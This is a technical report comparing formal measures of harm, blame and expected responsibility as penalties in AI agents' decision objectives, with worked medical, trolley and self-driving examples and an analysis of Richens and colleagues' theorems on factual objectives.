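Expected responsibility = Σ P(M, u) · dr(M, u), summed over the situations the agent considers possible.

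A situation consists of a causal model M and a context u, and dr(M, u) is the responsibility the action would have in that situation. Chockler and Halpern call the expected value of dr(M, u) the degree of blame.

The main example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. When all ten fire and the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. But before firing, each thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, so each has an expected responsibility of 1/10, including the man who killed the prisoner. If that man had been certain that his rifle held a blank, his expected responsibility would have been 0. A marksman who fired a blank but was certain it was the live bullet would have an expected responsibility of 1.

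The average can also combine doubts about the facts with fractional responsibility. Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility would be 0.
- Her rock and Billy's will hit together, so it would be 1/2.
- Her rock will hit just before Billy's, so it would be 1.
- Billy will not throw, so it would again be 1.

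Suzy's expected responsibility is 5/8, but the value of 1 for hitting first is open to dispute. To make the shattering depend on her throw, the modeller has to suppose that she didn't throw and Billy's rock still missed, although Billy never misses. If the modeller rules out that combination, her responsibility for hitting first falls to 1/2, and so does her expected responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern also show why it matters whether one takes the average before or after the outcome is known. Joe sprays insecticide on his field, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Assume that the spray never prevents a cold. Before Joe sprays, the probability that spraying will cause Glenn a cold is 10%. Once Glenn has a cold, the probability that the spray caused it is 10% / 30%, or one third. If a cold costs Glenn $300, Joe's share is $30 by the first figure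 and $100 by the second. A court could use the second figure once Glenn is ill, but an agent deciding whether to spray has only the first.

### Braham and van Hees's condition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, restates in structural causal models a condition that Braham and van Hees had put forward in 2012 in the language of game theory. On this view an agent is responsible for φ if:

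1. its action caused φ, and
2. it believed that some other available action was less likely to cause φ.

An agent can therefore avoid responsibility by choosing the action it thinks is least likely to cause φ, even if φ is very likely to happen anyway. Beckers notes that if causing an outcome simply meant making it more likely, this test would be the same as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

Braham and van Hees define causation differently, using the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An action causes φ if it belongs to some set of actual facts that guarantees φ whatever else varies, and the set would not guarantee φ without it. In an example Beckers takes from them, two assassins shoot a man in the heart at the same moment. Each shot guarantees the death by itself, so each passes the test. Holding fire would not have caused the death, so the first assassin chose the action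 more likely to cause it and is responsible.

Suppose the first assassin was certain that the second would fire. His degree of blameworthiness is 0, because the victim would have died either way. His expected responsibility is 1/2, because the death would have depended on his shot if the second had not fired. He is simply responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition.

Braham and van Hees's condition is either met or not, so it does not provide a penalty that varies in size. One way to get such a penalty is to subtract the lowest probability of causing φ among the agent's available actions from the probability that its chosen action causes φ. For the first assassin, this is 1 − 0 = 1. The condition also has a narrower scope than the other measures. Braham and van Hees treat φ as a direct result of everybody's strategies, with no steps in between, and Beckers argues that their account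 therefore cannot handle indirect causation. His own definition gives priority to minimising the probability of φ itself and considers their condition second.

### What each measure requires

The difference in probability that underlies blameworthiness is an interventional quantity, so a randomised trial can estimate it. This remains true after the cost discount if the designer supplies the costs as fixed numbers. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's general definition, however, the cost of an action a is the utility lost when only the cost variables are changed to their values under a and the rest of the world stays as it would otherwise be. This combines parts of two courses of events, so the cost is in general a counterfactual quantity.

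Expected responsibility and the probability of causing φ are counterfactual from the start, because both depend on actual causation. The aspirin trial shows the difference, since its results would be the same whether aspirin did nothing or reversed the outcome of every headache. Let φ be a lasting headache. The degree of blameworthiness for giving someone aspirin is 0 in both cases, since the probability of φ is a half either way. The probability that giving aspirin causes a lasting headache is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and so is the expected responsibility. (In the second case, withholding aspirin also scores 0.5, because it leaves people with headaches that aspirin would have cured.)

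The measures based on causation also take more computation. Computing a degree of blameworthiness takes only polynomial time in the number of situations and actions. Deciding whether an action is part of an actual cause requires searching for a suitable set of facts to hold fixed and then checking that no smaller cause would do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner place this problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing expected responsibility requires solving many problems of this difficulty, or of NP difficulty if every variable has only two values.

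### The blame-penalised objective

Let B(a, φ) stand for whichever measure of blame or expected responsibility the designer chooses. The blame-penalised objective is

V(a) = E[U | a] − μ · B(a, φ),

where μ is the weight on blame. This common form is set up here so that one can compare the measures with each other and with the harm penalty. It does not come from the works that define them.

The weight μ is an amount of utility, unlike the λ in the harm-penalised objective, which is a pure number because harm is already measured in utility. Blame lies between 0 and 1, so μ is the utility subtracted when the agent is fully to blame. It does not grow with the size of the loss unless the designer adjusts it to the severity of φ. If B is the degree of blameworthiness and U includes the agent's own costs, those costs count twice, because they lower the expected utility of a costly alternative and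 also reduce the agent's blame for rejecting it.

The effect of the penalty depends on φ as well as μ. Let U be minus the number of deaths and B the degree of blameworthiness, with no costs. In the lever case, if φ is the sixth person's death, leaving the lever alone scores −6 − 0.8μ and pulling it scores −5.2, so the agent pulls it for every μ ≥ 0. In the trolley problem, if φ is the death of the person on the side track, diverting the trolley scores −1 − μ and leaving it scores −5, so the agent lets five people die whenever μ is above 4. If φ is instead the death of the five, diverting scores −1 and not diverting scores −5 − μ, so the agent always diverts the trolley.

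### Planners that anticipate responsibility

In *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, Parker (2023) describes an agent that chooses plans by what it could turn out to be responsible for. The agent has a set of values, each of which a course of events either satisfies or violates. It is passively responsible for a violation if a different plan of its own would have prevented it, with the other agents' plans unchanged (the but-for test). Before acting, the agent goes through every combination of plans the others might follow and works out its responsibility in each.

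Parker tries several ways to turn the results into a ranking. One pools everything the agent might be responsible for across all cases. Another uses the worst single case. Parker calls this regret-minimising because it measures the gap between what happened and what the agent could have achieved. A stricter version, consistent regret, counts several violations together only if a single alternative plan would have prevented them all.

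A sensible ranking should not prefer a plan that turns out worse whatever the other agents do, but Parker finds that none of these rankings guarantees this. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) gives an example in which pooling fails, with five equally important values. One plan always satisfies four of them, but the one it violates depends on what the other agents do. A second plan always satisfies the same three. A third satisfies only the value that the first one violates. The first plan always does better than the second, yet it could make the agent responsible for violating three different values, compared with two for the second. The rankings based on regret can fail when the importance of one value depends on whether the agent satisfies another, because they leave out whatever the two plans have in common, which may affect how much the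 rest matters.

Parker tested the rankings in a simulation with two agents, four actions each and four values. Each plan was a single action, and the program decided at random which values each pair of actions satisfied. For comparison, he included optimistic agents, which choose the plan with the best possible outcome, pessimistic agents, which choose the plan with the least bad worst outcome, and agents that act at random. Over 100,000 runs for each pairing, the first agent's average utility was:

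| First agent | Same values, partner of the same type | Same values, random partner | Conflicting values, partner of the same type | Conflicting values, random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 14.6 | 12.3 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Regret-minimising | 19.5 | 13.1 | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| Consistent regret | 21.9 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 13.7 |

Optimists do best when they share values and can count on each other, whereas minimising consistent regret works best with a partner who acts at random. A planner that chose both agents' actions together achieved a utility of 48.5 when the agents shared values and 44.4 when their values conflicted, far more than any pair of separate agents. The simulation, which Parker describes as preliminary, measured only utility, so it does not show how often each type of agent was responsible for something bad.

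In the 2024 paper, Parker and colleagues drop pooling and judge a strategy by the worst responsibility it could bring in any single case. They also allow excuses. Suppose an ambulance can take either of two roads and another driver may block one of them. If the ambulance takes the blocked road, its driver has an excuse, because that road would have been the better choice if the other driver had blocked the other one. The ambulance driver has no excuse if the other road would have been at least as good in every case. Parker and colleagues call responsibility without an excuse "weak responsibility".

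The strategies that minimise passive responsibility are provably exactly those that minimise worst-case regret. The strategies that minimise weak responsibility are exactly the non-dominated ones, those for which no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. There is always at least one strategy that minimises both kinds of responsibility.

An agent that avoids responsibility in these senses therefore behaves just like one that follows familiar rules of decision theory, where the idea of minimising regret existed by about 1950. The equivalence holds partly because the agent's responsibility covers all of its values. There is no separate φ and no weight μ, so the agent never has to trade its goals against its blame. The agent also has no probabilities for what others will do, so a far-fetched possibility can affect its choice as much as a likely one. Parker and colleagues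 acknowledge that the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret may not be the best overall.

### Agents that weigh reward against responsibility

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) do include probabilities and a weight. They model several agents that act at the same time in a game with random outcomes. Each agent maximises its expected payoff minus a weight times its degree of responsibility for φ. This is the blame-penalised objective with their responsibility measure in place of B.

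Mu and Najib define the measure by taking any group of agents A and fixing its members' strategies. Everyone outside the group then does whatever makes φ least likely, and v(A) is the resulting probability of φ. An agent's contribution to a group is the amount by which v rises when the agent joins. Its degree of responsibility is the average of its contributions over all the orders in which the agents could join. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory of dividing a joint result.

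Their example has two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. If both brake, the probability of a crash is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Suppose neither does. Then:

- v of both cars is 1, because the crash is certain.
- v of car 1 alone is 0.6, because car 2 would brake and might fail to stop.
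- v of car 2 alone is 0.2, for the same reason.
- v of the empty group is 0.12.

Car 1's responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is 0.64. Car 2's is the average of 0.08 and 0.4, which is 0.24. Car 1 bears more because it was better able to stop. Together they bear 0.88, which is how much they raised the probability of a crash above the lowest level they could have achieved. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the agents' joint increase in probability, that agents with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an agent that contributes nothing gets no share.

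This degree of responsibility is interventional, despite the word "counterfactual" in the title, because every v is the probability of φ under one set of strategies. It is also close to the degree of blameworthiness. If car 2 is sure not to brake and braking has zero cost, car 1's degree of blameworthiness for not braking is 0.8, which is one of the two numbers that Mu and Najib average.

Each agent's best strategy depends on what the others do, so Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Their method first finds the strategies that meet a stated requirement, such as reaching a goal or avoiding a bad state, and then solves equations for an equilibrium among them. For these two kinds of requirement, they prove that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. They also extend a logic for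 verifying such systems so that a program can check whether an agent's responsibility stays below a given limit.

In their worked example, with a weight of 10, car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. These figures only illustrate the method, because the calculation uses different crash probabilities from the ones given earlier for the same junction. The original probabilities give a simpler equilibrium if braking delays each car by one unit of time and the penalty is the only other consideration. When the weight is below about 1.6, neither car brakes and they crash. Between 1.6 and 12.5, only car 1 brakes, and the probability of a crash is 0.2. Both cars brake only above 12.5, which lowers the probability to 0.12. Car 2 brakes only at such a high weight because, once car 1 is braking, car 2 can reduce the probability of a crash by only 0.08, so its penalty for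 driving on is small.

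## Why factual objectives fail, and whether blame measures escape

Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective can reliably keep an agent from doing needless harm. Their proof uses pairs of environments with identical outcome statistics but different harms, and one can test blame measures on the same pairs.

### Strictly harmful actions

Designers can disagree about λ, so the proof uses a standard that any harm-averse agent should meet. An action is strictly harmful in a given context if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Taking a strictly harmful action adds expected harm without adding expected utility, so no agent with a positive λ should take one.

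An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action, even if other maximising policies never do. In the treatment model, the survival rate is a strictly harmful objective because both treatments score 0.8, so an agent that maximises survival might give treatment 2.

The standard is lenient. If treatment 2 saved 80.1% of patients, it would no longer be strictly harmful, because no other action would match its survival rate. It would still kill about 10% of patients who would have lived untreated. So an agent that maximises the person's own expected utility can be strictly harmful only when two actions tie exactly.

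### The three theorems

By Theorem 2 in the paper, the harm-penalised objective is not strictly harmful in any environment if λ is above zero. The proof is that if another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, its harm-penalised score would be higher, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

The other two theorems concern a change in how outcomes depend on the action, the context and chance. Richens and colleagues call this an outcome distributional shift. The agent may retrain without limit after the shift, but it keeps the same objective.

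Both theorems also require the person to care enough about outcomes. For every pair of actions considered, the best outcome of each must be better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated fails this condition, which the paper calls outcome dependence. The theorems are:

- **Theorem 3.** If the condition holds for the default and one other action, there is a shift after which the person's own expected utility is a strictly harmful objective.
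- **Theorem 4.** If the condition holds for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is a shift after which that objective is strictly harmful.

Theorem 4 also covers rewards shaped to discourage harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's health, and its reward includes feedback from clinicians who mark down harmful actions by comparing them with standard treatment rules. The assistant can behave safely throughout training and still choose needlessly harmful treatments after a shift, even if it retrains fully.

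In the treatment model, for example, suppose the designer scores a death after treatment 2 as −1 instead of 0. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and treatment 1 still scores 0.8, so the agent chooses treatment 1, as doctors would. But the score penalises deaths after treatment 2 whether or not the drug caused them, and it would still do so if treatment 1 became the dangerous drug.

### How the proof works

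The aspirin trial described earlier is enough to show the proof of Theorem 4. Add a second painkiller to it, let the default be no pill, and let utility be 1 if the headache goes and 0 if it stays. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Half of all headaches go under each of the three actions, so all three have an expected utility of 0.5. In the general proof, outcome dependence guarantees that one can choose probabilities that make the expected utilities equal.
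2. Whether the second painkiller would work for someone is independent of whether their headache would go by itself. Its expected harm is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. In the first environment, aspirin does nothing, so its expected harm is 0. In the second, aspirin reverses the outcome of every headache, so its expected harm is 0.5.
4. The second painkiller is strictly harmful in the first environment, because aspirin has the same utility and does less harm. In the second environment, aspirin is strictly harmful for the same reason.
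5. A factual score depends only on the outcome statistics, so each action scores the same in both environments. An agent that prefers aspirin goes wrong in the second, and an agent that prefers the other painkiller goes wrong in the first. An indifferent agent could go wrong in either.

| Action | Recovery rate in both environments | Harm if aspirin does nothing | Harm if aspirin reverses outcomes |
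|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Aspirin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second painkiller | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The general proof starts with independent outcomes for all the actions, then changes how one action's outcomes pair with the default's. If the two non-default actions start with different harms, Richens and colleagues have the agent choose at random between the more harmful one and the default, with the odds set so that this mixture is as harmful as the other action. They then apply the same argument to the mixture.

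A harm-penalised agent makes the right choice in both environments because the formula for harm contains the true causal model. The agent could not tell from any amount of trial data which environment it was in, so with the wrong model it would make the same mistake as the others. Theorem 4 shows that an objective needs counterfactual information to avoid harm reliably, but not where the agent could get that information.

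### A dosing rule after a shift

Theorem 4 guarantees that a harmful shift exists but doesn't establish how likely one is. Richens and colleagues give a more realistic example using their model of aripiprazole doses. A risk-averse rule chooses the dose that maximises average improvement minus β times the variance. In the original model, this rule selects lower doses, which also do less harm.

Now suppose the improvement includes an additional random term, η · (10 − 0.5a), where a is the dose in mg and η is a standard normal variable. This extra variation is large in untreated patients and shrinks to zero at 20 mg. Richens and colleagues claim that, for every positive β, the risk-averse rule then chooses a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose with the highest average improvement.

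Calculation from the published parameters confirms that the chosen dose has less benefit. The risk-averse rule selects a dose between about 16.7 and 19.3 mg, depending on β, and the average improvement peaks at 19.3 mg. Whether the lower dose does more harm depends on how the new variation relates to the old:

| Dose | Average improvement | Harm with one combined noise term | Harm with separate noise terms |
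|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mg (β about 0.5) | 10.28 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The claim holds if a single random term drives both kinds of variation, as their formula for expected harm assumes. It fails if η is independent of the other terms, as it appears to be in their model. In that case the lower dose does less harm, so the risk-averse rule is still not strictly harmful. Both versions predict the same spread of improvement at every dose, so a trial could not tell them apart. The example therefore does not establish that this shift makes the rule harmful, but it does show how much a verdict about harm can depend on something no trial measures.

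### What the theorem does not rule out

Theorem 4 as stated does not hold for an objective that scores 1 for the default action and 0 for anything else. This objective is factual, since the score depends only on the action and the context. It is also never strictly harmful, because the default has zero expected harm in every environment and no action can have less. The proof does not cover this case because it restricts the agent to two non-default actions, or to one of them and a mixture.

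We can see what remains of the theorem by putting the default back among the options. If we swap the two drugs in the treatment model, treatment 1 kills the 20% who are allergic and treatment 2 has no effect on the 40% who are resistant. The survival rates are still 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either drug, but treatment 1 now has an expected harm of 0.1 and treatment 2 has none.

An agent with a factual objective makes the same choice before and after the swap. If it gives either drug, it is strictly harmful in one of the two environments. It can avoid this only by leaving everyone untreated, which results in 30 more deaths per 100 patients than treatment would. Theorem 4 therefore rules out a factual objective that reliably chooses the less harmful of two useful treatments, but not one that avoids strict harm by always taking the default.

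### Extending the argument to blameworthiness

This report, not the papers on harm or blame, extends the argument to blame. An objective that penalises the degree of blameworthiness is not strictly factual, because the measure takes a maximum over alternatives. An action's score therefore depends on what the other actions would have done, and no fixed score J has that score as its average, so Theorem 4 does not apply directly.

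The proof still works, because it only requires each action to have the same score in both environments. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame measure is interventional when the costs of the actions are fixed in advance, so each action has the same blame in both. The agent therefore makes the same choice in both environments for any μ and N, and that choice is strictly harmful in one of them unless it is the default.

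Adding a variance penalty would not help either, and nor would Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility, because both are interventional.

A designer could try to avoid this problem by choosing φ more carefully. Suppose φ is "the patient dies of an allergic reaction" and doctors can establish the cause of death. Treatment 2 then has a blameworthiness of 0.2 and treatment 1 has 0, so the agent gives treatment 1 for any positive μ. However, half the allergic patients would have died without treatment. If the allergy occurred only in patients who were not robust, treatment 2 would harm nobody, but its blameworthiness would still be 0.2. The cause of death is not enough to establish whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

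### Blame for the two treatments

Let φ be death from any cause, and ignore the costs of the actions. The measures then give these values in the original treatment model:

| Action | Probability of death | Degree of blameworthiness | Expected responsibility, any alternative | Expected responsibility, compared with no treatment only | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
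| Treatment 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The blameworthiness of no treatment is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, because either drug would have lowered the probability of death by that much. Neither drug has an alternative with a lower probability of death, so both have zero blameworthiness. Penalising blameworthiness gives the agent a stronger reason to treat, but no reason to prefer treatment 1.

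Expected responsibility is a counterfactual quantity. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the agent's action is responsible for a patient's death if some other action would have saved them. The degree of responsibility is always 0 or 1 here, because the definition holds the patient's traits fixed as background variables. Only the 4% of patients who are resistant to treatment 1, allergic to treatment 2 and not robust die whatever the agent does. Each action's expected responsibility is therefore its probability of death minus 0.04.

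The two drugs tie again because their death rates are equal. When the outcome is either life or death and no other variable lies between the action and the outcome, the share of unavoidable deaths is the same for every action. Subtracting that share from each death rate cannot change the order of the actions, so penalising expected responsibility ranks them exactly as the death rate does.

The tie breaks if the only alternative the modeller allows is to give no treatment. An action is then responsible only for the deaths of patients who would have lived untreated, so its expected responsibility equals its expected harm. The blame-penalised scores become 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1μ for treatment 2. Telling the treatments apart therefore requires both counterfactual information and the right choice of alternative.

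### What data can determine

Any measure that distinguishes between the treatments depends on how a patient's outcome under one treatment relates to the same patient's outcome under another. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) illustrates the resulting problem with a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. One possible penalty applies if a released arrestee commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. To calculate the expected penalty, the judge would need to know how often an arrestee would offend if released but not if supervised, and no data reveal this.

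Another penalty applies when the judge chooses a harsher measure although a more lenient one would have led to no crime. Its expected value depends only on how often people commit crimes under the lenient measure, so suitable data can determine it. A loss is additive if it is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of only one possible decision. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, describe additivity as necessary and sufficient for data to determine a single expected value.

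Together with the proof of Theorem 4, this result leaves the designer with two options, each with a drawback. An additive score has the same expected value in two environments with the same outcome statistics, so it cannot reliably direct the agent to the less harmful action. A non-additive score might do so, but outcome data alone do not determine its value.

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) rejects the conventional notion of counterfactual harm as a decision criterion when there are more than two possible outcomes. It proposes "interventionist harm", which uses only expected values under one action at a time, so any data that are enough to determine average treatment effects are also enough to determine the harm. The drawback is that interventionist harm does not change when the two drugs are swapped.

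The paper also objects that ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can lead to a cycle. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, and higher numbers are better outcomes:

| Treatment | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Switching from treatment A to treatment B makes one third of patients worse off and two thirds better off. The same is true of switching from B to C, and from C back to A. A designer who compares treatments in pairs by the number of people harmed could therefore keep switching without ever settling on one.

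The harm-penalised objective avoids this cycle because it compares every action with the same default and gives each one a single score. Koch and colleagues also defend counterfactual utilities against the charge that they are incoherent, and give axioms under which a decision-maker can consistently weigh harms more heavily than benefits.

### Limits on harm without a causal model

Penalising the upper limit on harm, as described earlier, keeps the agent from underestimating harm, but the limit is 0.2 for both treatments and so cannot separate them. There is also a lower limit,

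P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0) ≥ max{0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1)},

which is max{0, 0.5 − 0.8} = 0 for both.

Information about individual patients can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible limits by applying these formulas separately to each type of patient and averaging the results. Suppose a trial records a blood marker that half the patients have. The marker is unrelated to resistance or allergy, but 90% of patients with it are robust, compared with 10% of those without it.

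Treatment 1 then has a death rate of 4% in patients with the marker and 36% in the others. Its upper limit on harm is min{0.9, 0.04} = 0.04 in the first group and min{0.1, 0.36} = 0.1 in the second, which averages 0.07. Treatment 2 has a death rate of 20% in both groups, and its limits of 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.15. If the agent must choose one drug for everyone, penalising the upper limit favours treatment 1 at every positive λ. The marker breaks the tie because the two drugs' statistics now differ within each group.

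*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that the designer can obtain the best upper limit by dividing patients into just two groups. One group contains the patients for whom survival without treatment is less likely than death with it, and the other contains everyone else. Finding that division still requires good estimates of these probabilities for different kinds of patient.

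Even the tightest limits may leave a wide range. In the example, treatment 2's harm could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* notes that more information about patients does not guarantee a single answer. *What's the Harm?* finds that, in a comparison between the policy with the best average outcome and its exact opposite, the data can never rule out that the first policy harms nobody.

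### Inferring harm from an agent's behaviour

An outside observer faces a similar problem in working out how much harm an AI expects its own actions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the AI maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the outcome statistics for every action in the training environment. The observer can see what the AI does and what happens, but cannot inspect the model.

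In their example, a medical AI chooses between two drugs for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. The first drug succeeds 60% of the time in training and the second 40%. The AI then must treat patients who also take something that raises their blood pressure. One possible internal model gives the drugs success rates of 80% and 20% in these patients, and another gives 40% and 80%. Both models match the training data exactly, so the observer cannot predict which drug the AI will choose.

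For harm, Bellot and colleagues consider an outcome that is either good or bad. They ask how likely it is, under the AI's model, that an action produces the bad outcome when the default would have produced the good one. They show that the AI's behaviour determines only a range for this probability. (The inequality printed in the paper gives the range for a good outcome under both actions, but the event in their proof leads to the same limits on harm as before.) In the treatment model, the range is 0 to 0.2 for both drugs. An AI whose model implies that treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived could behave exactly like one whose model implies that it kills one such patient in five.

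An observer can learn even less from behaviour about counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether a person would have fared differently in another group. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the possible answers always span a range of width 1, so the observer can never conclude that an AI is close to fair in this sense.

These limits matter for testing agents before release. In the treatment model, a harm-penalised agent with the right causal model gives treatment 1, and so does an agent that receives −1 for each death after treatment 2. Testers could not distinguish the two agents by observing their choices there. If the two drugs swapped roles, the harm-penalised agent would switch to treatment 2 once its causal model was updated, while the other agent would keep giving treatment 1.

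## The comparison point: default action or best alternative

An agent that penalises harm and an agent that penalises blame can make opposite choices even when both know the true causal model and no other agent is involved. This is because the first compares every action with one default, while the second compares each action with whichever alternative would have done most to prevent φ.

### Withholding the only treatment

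Suppose treatment 1 is out of stock, so the agent can give a patient only treatment 2 or nothing. Let the default be no treatment, let φ be death from any cause, and let the blame measure be the degree of blameworthiness, with no costs.

| Action | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected harm | Blameworthiness | Harm-penalised score | Blame-penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.3μ |
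| Treatment 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.1λ | 0.8 |

The harm-penalised agent withholds treatment 2 when λ is above 3, so 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20. The blame-penalised agent gives treatment 2 at every μ.

The harm-penalised agent receives no penalty for withholding the drug from the 40 patients in 100 it would have saved, because the default always has zero expected harm. Richens and colleagues deny that this makes the default morally preferable, and they cite this case as one where treatment 2 may be the better choice. But their objective still leads the agent to withhold it once λ is high enough.

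The blame-penalised agent's choice depends on φ. If φ is "the patient dies of an allergic reaction", treatment 2 has a blameworthiness of 0.2 and giving no treatment has a blameworthiness of 0, so this agent also withholds the drug when μ is above 1.5.

### The omission problem

Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have enjoyed. Bob would have been better off with them, so the comparative account, taken literally, implies that Alice harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

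Richens and colleagues solve this problem by their choice of default action. Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so the default is to keep the clubs, and keeping them does no harm. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and refusing harms him. The causal model is the same in both stories, since Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him.

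They treat medical omissions in the same way. A passing bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, and so does a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1. The default is no treatment for the bystander and treatment 1 for the doctor. If both could have given either drug at no cost, the measures compare as follows:

| Who fails to act | Default | Expected harm | Designated outcome φ | Blameworthiness |
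|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, as a friend | Keep the clubs | 0 | Bob has no clubs | 1 |
| Alice, as a clerk | Hand over the clubs | 1 | Bob has no clubs | 1 |
| Bystander | No treatment | 0 | The patient dies | 0.3 |
| Doctor | Treatment 1 | 0.3 | The patient dies | 0.3 |

The friend and the clerk differ morally only in their defaults, as do the bystander and the doctor, and blameworthiness does not capture that difference. A designer can recover some of it through the costs, since Alice loses something by giving away her own clubs but not by handing over Bob's. The designer can also limit φ to outcomes that the agent has a duty to prevent.

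Duty doesn't always determine the default, however. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a doctor follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default were the action the guidelines require, the doctor would have taken it and the harm would be zero. Richens and colleagues instead use no treatment as the default, which gives a harm of 0.5, because they take the question to be about the drug rather than the doctor's duty. A person assessing harm after the event can choose a default by interpreting the question in this way, but a designer has to choose one before the agent acts, when there is no such question to interpret.

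### Whether every measure needs a baseline

One can object that this approach leaves the hard part to the user. Whether the bystander harmed the patient is a moral question, and the user must decide what the bystander ought to have done before applying the formula. Richens and colleagues note that some philosophers reject comparative accounts because it is often unclear which comparison to make.

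They reply that the question itself is unclear. Nobody can say whether a treatment is effective without specifying a comparison, such as a placebo or an older drug. The definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify the baseline either. They consider the freedom to choose one an advantage.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say much the same about their own definition, which measures harm against a default level of utility. People disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, and Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default.

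The reply works for a researcher reporting a treatment effect, but less well for an agent choosing an action. Changing the baseline of a treatment effect adds the same amount to every action's score, so the best action stays the same. Changing the default in the harm formula can change which action is best. In the treatment model, the expected harms are:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
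|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

Both drugs have an expected utility of 0.8, so at any positive λ the agent chooses the one with less harm. That is treatment 1 under the first two defaults and treatment 2 under the third. If treatment 2 is a hospital's standard drug and the designer makes it the default, the agent will prefer the drug that kills people who would have lived untreated.

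The default also affects whether the agent withholds treatment. Suppose treatment 1 is out of stock but remains the default because it is the usual standard of care. Treatment 2 then has an expected harm of 0.16, compared with 0.3 for no treatment, so the agent gives treatment 2 at every λ.

Richens and colleagues mention that one could avoid choosing a default by taking the largest harm over all possible defaults, though they find this undesirable in all their examples. In the table, this is the largest number in each row, which is 0.4 for no treatment and 0.16 for either drug. An agent using these figures would never withhold treatment 2 if it were the only drug available. But if both drugs were available, they would tie, and the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer treatment 1. Comparing with the best alternative therefore prevents needless deaths from withholding treatment, but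 it also removes the distinction between the two drugs that the harm penalty was meant to make.

### Bob, Tom and costly rescues

Blameworthiness has the opposite weakness. Without the discount for cost, an agent is to blame for any death it could have prevented, however high the cost of preventing it.

Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life. Suppose that Bob's life is worth 100 units in the objective and Tom's is worth 60, and that φ is Tom's death. Under the blame penalty without the discount, Bob scores −60 − μ if he does nothing and −100 if he saves Tom, so he sacrifices himself whenever μ is above 40. Under the harm penalty with doing nothing as the default, he lets Tom die at any λ, because letting Tom die does not count as harming him.

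With the discount, the threshold depends on N. The higher N is, the less cost matters. The threshold rises to 4,040 if N is 101, but only to about 44 if N is 1,000. A low N also reduces the blame for refusing smaller sacrifices. If N is 101, refusing a rescue that costs 50 units has a blameworthiness of only about 0.5.

An AI assistant with access to its owner's savings faces a similar choice if φ is a stranger's death and a donation would prevent it. The owner would pay for the donation, so the discount will protect the owner's money only if the designer counts that money as a cost of the assistant's actions.

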